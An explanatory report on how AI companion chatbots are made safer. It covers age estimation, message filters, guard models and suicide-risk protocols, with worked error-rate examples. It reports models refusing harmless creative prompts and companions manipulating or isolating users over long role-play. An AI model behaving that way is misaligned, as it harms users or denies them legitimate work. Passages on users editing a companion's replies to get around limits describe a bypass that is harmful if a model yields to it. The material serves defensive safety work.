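Suppose a companion service has 100,000 users, of whom 10,000 are minors. Its estimator passes 5% of the minors as adults and flags 8% of the adults as minors. (These rates are invented.) The results are:

- 500 minors get the adult product, and the estimator correctly flags the other 9,500.
- 7,200 of the 90,000 adults are flagged and need a further check to get the adult product.
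- The estimator flags 16,700 people in total, and 43% of them are adults.

Raising the estimated age at which a user counts as an adult lets fewer minors through but flags more adults. The table adds two more invented pairs of rates.

| Threshold | Minors who get the adult product | Adults flagged | Share of flagged users who are adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1,200 (12%) | 2,700 (3%) | 23% |
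| Original | 500 (5%) | 7,200 (8%) | 43% |
| Higher | 200 (2%) | 13,500 (15%) | 58% |

Moving from the lower threshold to the original one catches 700 more minors and flags 4,500 more adults, or about six adults for each minor. Moving from the original threshold to the next one catches only 300 more minors and flags 6,300 more adults, or 21 for each minor. Most of the minors still missed are probably 16 or 17, because they are the hardest to distinguish from adults.

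As with any detector, false flags make up a larger share of all flags when true cases are rarer. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 users were minors, 89% of the users flagged at the original rates would be adults.

Operators usually offer flagged users a second, stronger check. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part F* describes how such sequences of checks can reduce error rates. But a second check also gives minors another chance to pass. If all 9,500 flagged minors tried it and 5% succeeded, another 475 would get the adult product, almost doubling the 500 whom the first check missed. And if a quarter of the 7,200 flagged adults refused to take a selfie, 1,800 adults would stay in the minors' version.

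### How OpenAI predicts age, and what changes for teenagers

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how use changes over time and the age the user gave. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics of conversation. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age or has too little information, it applies the teenage protections.

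OpenAI's age prediction can change, so an adult account may move into the teenage version after months of normal use. The user then receives an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government document or both. Persona deletes them within seven days, according to OpenAI, which receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. Once a user verifies their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. A user who doesn't want to verify can generally stay in the teenage version.

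OpenAI admits that its predictions aren't perfect, but its help page gives no error rate. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder, drawing on the same report, put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT each week at about 100 million. If the error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would be in the adult version. The 12% figure dates from March 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had also put some adults in the teenage version.

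Since 18 August 2026, that version has been called ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI automatically gives it to users who state an age between 13 and 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. It limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and content promoting unhealthy dieting, and it shows reminders to take breaks. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also describes rules that require the chatbot to avoid romantic talk, not to make teenagers rely on it emotionally, and never to suggest that it is conscious or can feel. Applying these rules to a companion chatbot would remove many of its defining features.

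Parents with linked accounts can set "Quiet Hours", when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and manage some other settings. They can receive notifications in limited high-risk situations but can't read the conversations. These tools have a large gap because both the teenager and the parent must opt in, as ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) points out. The content limits and break reminders don't depend on a parent, so they are likely to reach many more teenagers.

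### How Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI went further. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks, Fortune reported. Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists 25 November as the date the ban took effect. Character.AI planned to let teenagers make videos, stories and streams with characters instead, and they could still read their old chats.

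Character.AI combined an in-house model with outside services such as Persona to decide who is under 18, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. PiunikaWeb (2025) describes the order of the checks. The system first analyses account data, and users it judges to be adults don't have to do anything. Users who dispute being flagged as under 18 can take a selfie. Persona asks for an identity document only if the selfie check fails, and Character.AI says it never sees the document.

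This sequence spares most adults the stronger checks, but a minor whom the account analysis mistakes for an adult never reaches the selfie stage. The rollout was also uneven. On the day of the deadline, PiunikaWeb reported that users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand, and some adults in the United States, had seen no age checks.

Wrongly classifying an adult as a minor also has a greater effect on Character.AI than on ChatGPT. The adult can still ask questions and hold conversations in ChatGPT for Teens, but loses the main reason for using Character.AI. Minors have more reason to evade a check that ends a relationship with a favourite character than one that tones down some replies. A stricter rule therefore needs a more accurate age check, but probably makes accuracy harder to achieve.

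### The privacy objection

The main objection to age assurance is that protecting minors requires information from everyone. An adult may confide in a companion chatbot because it doesn't know who they are. A passport scan removes that anonymity, and a leak could connect a real name with intimate conversations. Some people will avoid the service or censor themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a broader case against a draft of the 2026 amendments to California's act. It argued in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) that requiring all browsers and websites to collect ages would endanger users' speech, privacy and security. The final text dropped that requirement but kept the age brackets.

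Kelley Drye cites a data breach at Discord, a messaging platform, as the latest example of what can go wrong when individual services check ages. Biometric Update quotes a warning from the Australian trial's preliminary findings that some providers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace a person's age checks. These tools require providers to keep records they could otherwise delete.

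Supporters of age assurance reply that an operator needs to know only whether a user is old enough, and a well-designed check can reveal little else. Discord says that its facial estimation now runs entirely on the user's device and that its vendors pass back only an age signal. California's bracket signal reveals even less about the user's body or identity because it involves neither a face nor a document. This answers the worry about stored passports well, if companies delete data as promised. OpenAI could protect privacy further, because it doesn't need a date of birth to know that someone is over 18.

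The reply is weaker when the operator infers age from behaviour, because the operator already holds the chats and analyses them itself, and deleting selfies doesn't change that. A ChatGPT user can stop the predictions by verifying their age, but then has to show Persona their face or an identity document. TechRadar found that some adults placed in the teenage version objected to doing this.

An operator could instead give every user the protections meant for minors. It then wouldn't need to collect anyone's age for its safety features, and no minor could miss out on them by passing as an adult. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, an earlier law on children's privacy, similarly lets businesses either estimate users' ages or give all consumers the privacy protections meant for children, according to a bill summary from Plural Policy. But adults would lose things they may legitimately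 want, such as romantic role-play on ChatGPT and open-ended chat on Character.AI.

An operator can also give some protections to every user and make only the others depend on age. Adults in crisis need a hotline number too, and reminders to take a break and notices that the chatbot is an AI inconvenience them very little, so there is no good reason to limit these to minors. Only sexual role-play and, on some services, open-ended chat would then require an age check. In the worked example, the 500 minors who passed as adults would still get the adult product, but with crisis referrals and break reminders.

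## Filtering messages, replies and characters while the product runs

Once an operator has decided which rules apply to an account, software filters apply them by checking the conversation's text and images while people use the product. The operator can change a filter without retraining the companion's model.

### Blocklists, hashes, classifiers and judges

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which searches messages for listed words and phrases. It is fast and cheap to run, and staff can easily see why it blocked a message. But it ignores meaning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on needless refusals, gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. A blocklist containing "kill" would block this question but let through a threat that used none of the listed words. Users also learn which words to avoid. Even so, Chub AI, a character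 platform, told eSafety that a blocklist was its only check on users' messages for new child sexual abuse material.

Hash-matching looks for images already confirmed as child sexual abuse material. Software converts each confirmed image into a hash, a string of characters that identifies it, and a database stores the hashes. When a user uploads a picture, the operator computes its hash and looks for a match. Character.AI said it did this with a tool called PhotoDNA. The method can't recognise new images, including those an AI model has just generated, and it doesn't check text.

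A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise a threat in wording that wasn't in those examples. OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, along with Safer, a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn. Many newer text classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label conversations as safe or unsafe. Guard models are usually good at detecting the harms they were trained on, such as violence and hate speech, but a companion's message discouraging a user from seeing friends may not fit any of their categories.

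The most flexible option is a general language model used as a judge. The operator gives it a written policy and the conversation, and asks whether the conversation breaks the policy. The operator can then change the rules by editing the policy. Judges are usually the slowest and most expensive of these tools, because a large model has to read the text at every check. A judge would also approve harmful conversations if its policy allowed them. Fortune described internal Meta documents, obtained by Reuters, which suggested that the company's guidelines allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them.

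### Checking a character before anyone talks to it

Several parts of a user-written character can break the rules. JanitorAI, a character platform, applies its harassment rules to titles, images, tags, descriptions and lorebooks (background notes that the software adds to the model's input when relevant). Under a separate rule, JanitorAI may remove a character whose age is vague or contradictory, even if nothing confirms that the character is a minor. This will affect some characters that are acceptable, but without the rule a writer could avoid removal by putting "aged 19" above a description of a child.

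Operators can limit who sees a character without deleting it. OpenAI scans GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build, and can stop a problematic one from being distributed. The builder can then edit it or appeal. Chai told eSafety that it removed characters from its public feed and default search when a classifier flagged them as inappropriate for children. Nomi didn't let users share characters, which limited a harmful character's audience to its creator.

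One check on a character can prevent thousands of bad conversations, but platforms miss many characters they should catch. Futurism found characters on Character.AI that were suicide-themed and others that role-played child sexual abuse with users, all in breach of the company's terms. Internet Matters, an online safety organisation, says that Character.AI has since removed rule-breaking characters but still has some depicting Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell. Under-18s can't chat with them but can read their opening messages. Users write those messages, so a filter that runs only on the model's replies doesn't check them.

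A character can also pass every check and behave badly later, because reviewers can tell very little from a description, such as that of a friendly librarian, about what the model will write after two hours of role-play.

### Instructions to the model and checks on the user's message

Developers can use the system prompt to tell the model what to refuse. Nomi told eSafety that it had given every companion a hidden instruction to reject child sexual abuse content and encouragement of self-harm. This adds almost no delay and lets the companion decline in its own voice. However, nothing checks that the model follows the instruction, and the character description and a long conversation may make it less likely to refuse.

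An input filter can stop an explicit request before the model generates anything. It does badly when a message's meaning depends on earlier messages. "Yes, go on" is harmless in most conversations, but it could also be a request to continue a scene that the operator prohibits.

Users can sometimes change the conversation without sending a message, by editing one of the companion's replies. At the next turn, the model reads the edited version as its own earlier words. In December 2024, Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* reported that Character.AI had developed a separate model for teenagers to steer them away from sensitive or suggestive content. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* adds that the changes restricted users' ability to edit the chatbot's replies, which they could use to get around the limits.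 An operator that allows editing should filter the edits too.

### Checking a reply whole or as it streams

Chatbots often stream their replies, displaying the text as the model generates it. An output filter that checks only complete replies may therefore catch harmful text after the user has read it. Holding each reply back until the filter has finished avoids this but makes the user wait.

Checking every token avoids the wait, but it means the filter has to judge unfinished replies. Suppose a companion writes, "You should hit him back, is what my brother would say, and he'd be wrong." After the first five words, the reply looks like encouragement to violence. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) explains that a classifier trained on complete replies treats each fragment as if it were complete. It proposes training the classifier on replies with labels for individual tokens.

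In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose checking replies one sentence at a time. The system holds each sentence in a buffer while the filter checks it and the model writes the next one. The user sees only sentences that have passed. Across five sets of test replies, the filter caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones.

A streaming filter makes many decisions about each reply, and one mistake is enough to interrupt it. On the researchers' own test set, which included the models' written reasoning, the version of Qwen3Guard built for complete replies flagged 45% of safe replies at some point during streaming, while the version built for streaming flagged 13%. SentGuard's developers trained it on data built the same way as this set, but it also did well on other teams' tests.

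Many companion replies are so short that streaming hardly matters. In a collection of Replika conversations described below, the average conversation had seven messages and 378 characters, or about 54 characters per message. An operator can check a reply that short in full before displaying it. Sentence-level checks are more useful for role-play that runs to several paragraphs.

### How a filter misses a slow change

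A filter that checks only the latest message might miss a companion chatbot gradually turning a user against their friends. Suppose the chatbot says "Your friends sound busy" at message 5, "They never ask how you are, do they?" at message 20, and "You don't need them. You have me." at message 50. The filter might treat the last message as ordinary romance.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten language models behaved as companions over several turns. Another model played the user and pushed each companion towards a particular kind of harm. On average, 9.8% of conversations with one reply were unsafe, compared with 28.1% of those with seven. This increase doesn't prove that each reply becomes riskier, because longer conversations give a companion more chances to fail. Ordinary users also wouldn't apply such pressure. But the harm appeared in the first reply in only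 16% of the unsafe seven-reply conversations, so testing only first replies would have missed most of the failures. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) makes the same criticism of safety audits that use isolated prompts.

One solution is to give the filter the whole conversation at every turn. This gets expensive. Over fifty messages, the filter would process 1,275 messages (1 + 2 + … + 50) instead of 50. A cheaper method keeps a running score:

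new total = 0.9 × old total + score of the latest message

Suppose the threshold for a single message is 0.7, and every message in a conversation scores 0.2. No message comes close to the threshold, but the running total passes 1 at the seventh message and levels off near 2. If each message scores 0.02 instead, the total levels off near 0.2. Multiplying the total by 0.9 before adding each new score makes old messages count for less, so one bad joke doesn't raise the user's total permanently. The method still can't distinguish a frightening story from a frightening relationship, because both raise the total.

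*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) develops a model that tracks risk across a conversation and compares it with existing guard models. It scores them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation is rated riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On artificial dialogues like those used in training, the guard models it compared were almost perfect. On dialogues written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, the new model 0.919 and a small version of Llama Guard 3 0.695. An operator therefore shouldn't choose a filter based only on its results on artificial dialogues.

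### What happens after a flag

The system can block the flagged text and show a notice. Character.AI told eSafety that when it filtered a reply, a pop-up warned the user to follow its rules. This may seem unfair to a user whose message was innocent. A user's own message can also trigger a warning. Nomi said it told users to stop when they asked for prohibited images, and kept their requests for later safety tests.

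The system can have the model generate another reply instead of showing an error. Each attempt involves some randomness, so the second may be acceptable. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation* recommends that companions move from supportive agreement to gentle challenge or redirection when signs of risk appear, and the system could add an instruction to do this before the new attempt.

A system can also generate several candidate replies and choose among them by reward score, as Irvine and colleagues did at Chai to increase engagement. An operator can use this method for safety by rejecting the candidates that break the rules and ranking the rest. Chai told eSafety that it used a reward model to prevent harmful outputs from the models it hosted.

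Suppose the system generates four candidate replies and the filter has a 20% chance of rejecting each one. If the rejections are independent, the chance that it rejects all four is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or about one turn in 625.

But the candidates all answer the same conversation, so the rejections aren't independent. Suppose that in one turn out of five, the user asks for something prohibited and the filter rejects 80% of candidates. In the other four, it rejects 5%. The average is still 20%, but the filter now rejects all four candidates in about 8.2% of turns, roughly 50 times as often as it would if rejections were independent. Doubling the number of candidates to eight only reduces this to 3.4%, and the operator must pay for the extra replies.

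Repeated attempts also give a harmful reply more chances to get past the filter. Suppose the filter catches 90% of harmful candidates and never rejects a harmless one. If half of 1,000 candidates are harmful, 50 harmful and 500 harmless ones pass, so 9% of those that pass are harmful. If 950 are harmful, 95 harmful and 50 harmless ones pass, and the harmful share rises to 66%. Ranking the candidates that pass by engagement could make matters worse if the harmful ones are more engaging.

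An operator should therefore limit the number of attempts and have a fallback ready. Chai said that when it flagged a user's message as inappropriate, a different model, trained for the purpose, replied and made clear that the message wasn't acceptable. This model doesn't have to continue the scene that caused the problem, but the user may notice that a favourite character suddenly sounds different.

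### How well current detectors work on companion conversations

Liao and colleagues also tested several detectors on 857 examples from their simulated conversations, 528 unsafe and 329 safe. They trained one, CompanionGuard, on similar examples. They report accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The approximate rates below follow from those figures.

| Detector | Unsafe examples caught (recall) | Safe examples wrongly flagged (false positive rate) |
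|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 23% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, with the study's policy | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 47% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge | 71% | 36% |
| CompanionGuard | 74% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | 82% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna as judge | 94% | 73% |

GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest F1 score, 78.6 out of 100, but it achieved its high recall mostly by flagging nearly everything. A program that flagged everything would have scored 76.2. CompanionGuard balances recall and false alarms better, though it would still interrupt far too many conversations if these rates held in everyday use.

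They probably wouldn't. Most of the safe examples end just before the companion's first harmful reply, when the conversation is already going wrong, so they are unusually hard to classify. The labels also came from Claude Sonnet 5, which agreed closely with human raters but was one of the judges tested. On a separate set of real conversations, CompanionGuard's F1 fell from 77 to 59. That was still about twice Llama Guard 3's score.

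The guard models did much better on general safety tests. Yu and colleagues report average F1 scores of 81.9 for Llama Guard 3 and 88.5 for Qwen3Guard on complete replies, compared with 35 and 56 in the companion test. The newer Llama Guard 4 scored slightly lower than Llama Guard 3 in that comparison and in the published results collected by *Predict, Don't React* (2026).

The guard models were weakest at detecting harm within the relationship between user and companion. Llama Guard 3 scored zero for control, manipulation, infidelity and disregard for the user, even when Liao and colleagues gave it their own list of harms. CompanionGuard scored 78 for control but only 24 for disregard, which often involves the companion failing to say something.

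For *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) instead collected screenshots of real Replika conversations from Reddit, labelled 2,123 of them and asked 20 language models to judge them. The false positive rate ranged from 3% to 90%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9% and GPT-5.4 at 26%. Mistral Medium 3 had the highest rate, wrongly flagging 417 of 465 harmless conversations. A low false positive rate doesn't by itself make a model a good judge, since the model with the 3% rate put only about half of all conversations in the right category.

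These rates are higher than an operator should expect in everyday use, because the set contains only conversations that at least four of six screening models had already flagged. The large differences between the 20 judges are still informative, because all of them received the same conversations and instructions. Manipulation was the hardest category, and every judge was right less than 80% of the time when it labelled a conversation as manipulation.

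Companion companies have published little that would allow a comparison with their own filters. Chai described its tools' error rates to eSafety only as high, medium or low. Nomi said it no longer recorded the rates for some tools and didn't know them for others, and Chub AI had none.

### Different thresholds for adults and minors

An operator can use the same classifier for adults and minors but set a lower threshold for minors. Character.AI told eSafety that its under-18 version, which has since closed, used classifiers adjusted to filter more content on harmful topics.

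The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a reply breaks the rules, M the cost of showing a reply that does, and B the cost of blocking one that doesn't. Showing the reply has an expected cost of p × M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. The operator should block the reply when

p > B / (B + M)

Suppose an operator considers showing a sexual reply to a 14-year-old 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. It should then block any reply with more than a 1 in 20 (5%) probability of being sexual. For a violent scene in an adult's fantasy story, it might consider the two mistakes equally bad and block only above 50%. These thresholds work only if the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 5% of replies scoring 0.05 break the rules, and many classifiers need adjustment to meet that condition.

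Some thresholds should be the same for users of all ages, such as the one for sexual content involving children, which is prohibited for everyone. For other content, separate thresholds for adults and minors work only as well as the age check.

### Over-blocking in fiction and role-play

A filter that can't recognise fiction will block many harmless scenes. Ren and colleagues' collection includes one such scene, in which attackers drag a character away and then turn on one another. Some judges labelled it physical aggression.

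Current commercial models make similar mistakes. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts as prohibited cyber content, even when they were retried.

Small error rates add up in long role-play. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of replies and its mistakes are independent, a scene with 50 replies has about a 40% chance of at least one interruption. The chance is probably higher in a horror story. *Beyond Automation* (2025), an opinion essay, argues that safety filters risk suppressing creativity and flattening emotional expression. Heavy-handed moderation also has a commercial cost, since Chai's early research found that it seemed to put users off. Interruptions may matter more to people writing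 about abuse they have experienced than to people using the chatbot for entertainment.

Users could easily evade a filter that exempted everything labelled as fiction. A better rule considers what harm the text could cause outside the story. It would allow a villain to threaten to poison the king, but block a working recipe for poison in the villain's dialogue, because a reader could use it.

### The dispute over sentiment analysis

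eSafety and Chai disagree about whether an operator should analyse users' feelings in a storytelling product. eSafety argues that sentiment analysis can reveal when a conversation is drifting towards harm, so that the system can offer safer replies, stop the chat or alert staff. It acknowledges that some methods struggle with intent and coded language, but says that suitably trained language models can interpret both.

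Chai's objection that the method doesn't suit fiction is reasonable when applied to simple sentiment scores. A user writing a widow's funeral speech will produce very negative text but may be enjoying the work. Chai told eSafety that it classified the intent behind a message instead.

Yet intent classification also has to determine whether the words express the user's own feelings or a character's, which is difficult. Chai's objection is weaker against the method eSafety describes, which would look for changes over a conversation and consider context. If a user has written cheerful adventures for weeks and then starts making every character hopeless, it may be appropriate to ask a gentle question outside the story, even though no single scene would justify blocking.

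Nomi took a third position, saying that a well-trained companion model learns to recognise and respond to distress without a separate tool. That may often be true, but it relies on the same model that has been playing along with the user to detect the distress. Character.AI told eSafety that it was developing a sentiment analysis mechanism.

All of these methods depend on users putting their feelings into words. In eSafety's survey, only 10% of children who said a chatbot had made them feel something negative told the chatbot about it every time or most of the time.

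## Recognising suicide and self-harm risk and referring the user to help

A filter can stop a harmful reply and still do nothing for the person who was about to read it. Operators therefore need a crisis protocol, a documented procedure for detecting suicide or self-harm risk, limiting harmful replies and referring the user to help. California requires companion platforms to have one, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) explains. A full protocol has seven steps:

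1. Detect a sign of risk in what the user writes, says or uploads.
2. Grade how serious and how immediate the risk appears to be.
3. Restrain the chatbot's reply.
4. Show a crisis referral.
5. Continue the conversation or end it.
6. Escalate to a human reviewer, a parent or the emergency services if a referral isn't enough.
7. Record what happened.

### Four ways to detect risk

A term list for suicide risk, like any other blocklist, matches words regardless of meaning. It flags "This commute makes me want to kill myself" and misses "Everyone would be better off without me". Someone has to maintain a list for each language and keep up with slang. But a term list works the same at message 3,000 as at message 3, so it's a useful backup even in a system with better detectors.

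A trained classifier can catch "Everyone would be better off without me", and its score lets the operator respond differently to different levels of risk. But the score may be too low. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

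The chat model can also judge the risk itself. It already has the character, the story and the earlier messages in its input, so it's better placed to tell a user's despair from a fictional character's, and it can ask the user when this is unclear. But detection and reply tend to fail together, which is also a drawback of Nomi's reliance on its companion model to notice distress. OpenAI says its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so ChatGPT might point to a hotline at first but eventually give an answer that breaks its rules. The operator also gets no score or record unless it instructs the model to produce one.

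Checking the whole conversation can reveal risk that no single message shows. Suppose a user says on Monday that they have stopped sleeping, mentions on Wednesday that they gave away a guitar, and asks on Friday who would look after their dog. Each message could have an innocent explanation, but together they should prompt the chatbot to check on the user. To connect messages from separate chats, the system has to store something from each chat. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another.

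Combining these methods makes sense. A term list and a classifier can check every message with little compute, and moderate scores can trigger a slower check of the conversation. The chat model can then ask the user directly about suicide or self-harm.

### Explicit and passive statements

Some users state their intent explicitly, as in "I'm going to kill myself tonight." Others express what clinicians call passive suicidal ideation, which is a wish to be dead or not to wake up, without any thought of acting on it. Other statements are indirect, such as a sudden goodbye or a question about who would inherit a pet. Passive and indirect statements are harder to detect because healthy people often use similar words when they are tired, grieving or interested in philosophy.

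*Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* (Wrigley and Hanson, 2026), an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, describes pilot studies in which language models responded well to explicit statements but inconsistently to passive or ambiguous ones. Wrigley and Hanson call this difference a "critical gap". In one test, a user wrote, "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen." The model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Pilot studies are too small to give a reliable miss rate, and a single example can't give one either. Still, it is very plausible that models handle passive or ambiguous statements less well, because explicit statements are the easiest for any detector to recognise.

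In a larger study reported by Fortune (2025), researchers led by Ryan McBain of RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had graded by risk. The chatbots broadly separated the riskiest questions from the safest, but they didn't reliably distinguish the levels in between. The study measured whether they would answer a question, not whether they noticed that the user was at risk. The researchers also acknowledged that they hadn't tested conversations with several turns, which are common among young people who treat a chatbot as a companion.

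OpenAI has since changed its written rules for ChatGPT so that the model gives more weight to indirect signals. For a companion operator, the easiest improvement may be to have the chatbot ask a question such as "Are you having thoughts of suicide?" whenever a message is ambiguous. Asking takes seconds and can clarify what the user meant.

*Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi et al., 2014) reviewed 13 studies, and none found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about suicide. Many people worry that asking could plant the idea, and this result is a good reason not to avoid the subject, although the questions in these studies came from people or questionnaires, not from companions.

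### Grading the risk

Some operators may prefer to show the same notice for every flag. This is fast and doesn't rely on a doubtful estimate of how serious the danger is. However, it gives the operator no basis for deciding when to involve another person, and someone who mentions a sad film gets the same response as someone who plans to attempt suicide that night.

Clinicians often grade risk with a structured set of questions. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) is one of the most widely used, and its short screening version asks whether the person has:

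1. wished to be dead, or to go to sleep and not wake up;
2. had thoughts of killing themselves;
3. thought about how they might do it;
4. had some intention of acting on those thoughts;
5. worked out details of a plan and intended to carry it out;
6. done anything, started to do anything or prepared to do anything to end their life.

The first five questions usually cover the past month, and the last covers the person's lifetime and the past three months. Someone who answers yes only to the first or second question usually falls into the lowest risk group, while suicidal intent, a plan or recent suicidal behaviour indicates high risk.

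The scale gives an operator sensible terms for describing risk, and a developer could use its levels to label training examples. But software can't just fill in the form from a chat log, because the scale depends on answers to its questions, and a user who has never mentioned a plan may still have one. If the software records silence as "no", missing information lowers the person's risk score.

Timing can also be unclear. "I tried it once" could refer to last week or to 15 years ago, and the two count differently on the scale. An interviewer also knows that the person is talking about themselves, whereas a companion chatbot's user may be writing dialogue for a character, such as a soldier.

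Researchers validated the C-SSRS on answers that people gave to clinicians or on questionnaires. Those studies didn't measure how accurate the levels are when a program infers them from months of conversation. Suicidal thoughts are also much more common in a psychiatric clinic than among an app's users, so the same answer can imply different odds that a person has them. In a clinic, a worrying answer leads to a professional assessment, which a chat app usually can't provide.

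The companion could fill in the missing answers by asking the C-SSRS questions itself. But users might answer it differently than they would a nurse, especially if they had learned that a "yes" ended the conversation or alerted their parents. The operator would need to test this version before relying on it.

### What the error rates mean for a million users

In an October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of people using ChatGPT in any one week show "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" in their chats. This figure excludes people who gave only passive or indirect signs. OpenAI separately estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

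It's easy to confuse the share of users with the share of conversations. heise's *ChatGPT*, for example, described the 0.15% as a share of weekly conversations and worked out that 800 million users would produce 1.2 million such conversations. OpenAI's estimate is a share of users, so it would mean 1.2 million people, some of whom may have had several such conversations. OpenAI adds that these cases are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly.

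Suppose a detector checks 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk. Assume that it has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. (Both rates are invented.)

- It correctly flags 1,350 of the 1,500 users at risk and misses 150.
- It wrongly flags 9,985 of the other 998,500.
- It flags 11,335 users in total, so its precision is about 12%.

A better detector with the same recall but a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1,000 users. Its precision would rise to about 57%, meaning that about 43% of its flags would still be wrong.

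Companion apps may attract more people in distress than ChatGPT does, so the table also includes a hypothetical service where 1% of users are at risk each week.

| Users at risk | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.15% | 0.1% | 1,350 | About 1,000 | 57% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

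An operator therefore can't assume that another company's precision will hold for its own users. OpenAI compares detecting risk to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

The calculation treats the detector as making one decision about each user per week, but most detectors check individual messages. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, a user who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag. To reduce that chance to 0.1%, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless messages. Companion users often send far more than 100 messages a week, so even a very low error rate per message may be much too high if the system treats a single flag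 as an emergency.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" detection

Laws in nearly a dozen US states now require protocols for companion chatbots, and several require operators to detect risk using "evidence-based methods". Wrigley and Hanson argue that operators can't tell what would satisfy this requirement. They know of no scalable and highly accurate or universally validated method for predicting, outside strict clinical settings, whether someone intends to self-harm or die by suicide.

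Two candidate methods for recognising risk are natural language processing, in which software looks for signs of risk in text, and ecological momentary assessment, in which people answer short surveys about their feelings during the day. Both depend on what people choose to report, and willingness to answer surveys varies between groups and study designs. There is also little agreement on which signals best predict self-harm.

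Their argument is strong against operators that claim to predict suicide, but weaker against a requirement to recognise what users have already said. A detector can recognise "I'm going to kill myself tonight" without predicting whether the person will do it, and an operator can compare the detector's flags with the judgements of trained clinicians. This comparison would be evidence, although passive statements would remain difficult and clinicians would sometimes disagree. A regulator could make the term much clearer by specifying what operators must test and publish.

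Wrigley and Hanson also argue that better detection conflicts with privacy, because operators have to analyse intimate conversations and may need to keep them. A conclusion that a user is suicidal is itself sensitive information, and laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act restrict how companies use health data they infer.

Privacy protections can also make the data used to train a detector less useful. One standard method of anonymising US medical records removes 18 kinds of identifying detail, which can remove the context needed to understand a remark. If developers keep that context, a powerful model may be able to identify the person from distinctive details. If people can withdraw consent for the use of their data, those most at risk may disappear from the training set.

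Safety conflicts with privacy much less at some steps than at others. Software can score a message, show a hotline number and discard the score, without telling anyone or adding to a profile. Tracking a user's decline over several weeks and sending a case to a reviewer both require stored data. An operator can therefore keep very little data about most users and store more only after repeated or serious signs. Wrigley and Hanson suggest that lawmakers consider human review of cases that models may miss, and clarify legal protections for operators that try to balance safety with privacy.

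### Restraining the reply and showing the referral

After the system flags a message, it should limit what the companion can say. The reply shouldn't give information about methods, agree that the user is a burden, romanticise death or discourage the user from telling anyone. These limits also apply in fiction if the details would be useful outside the story.

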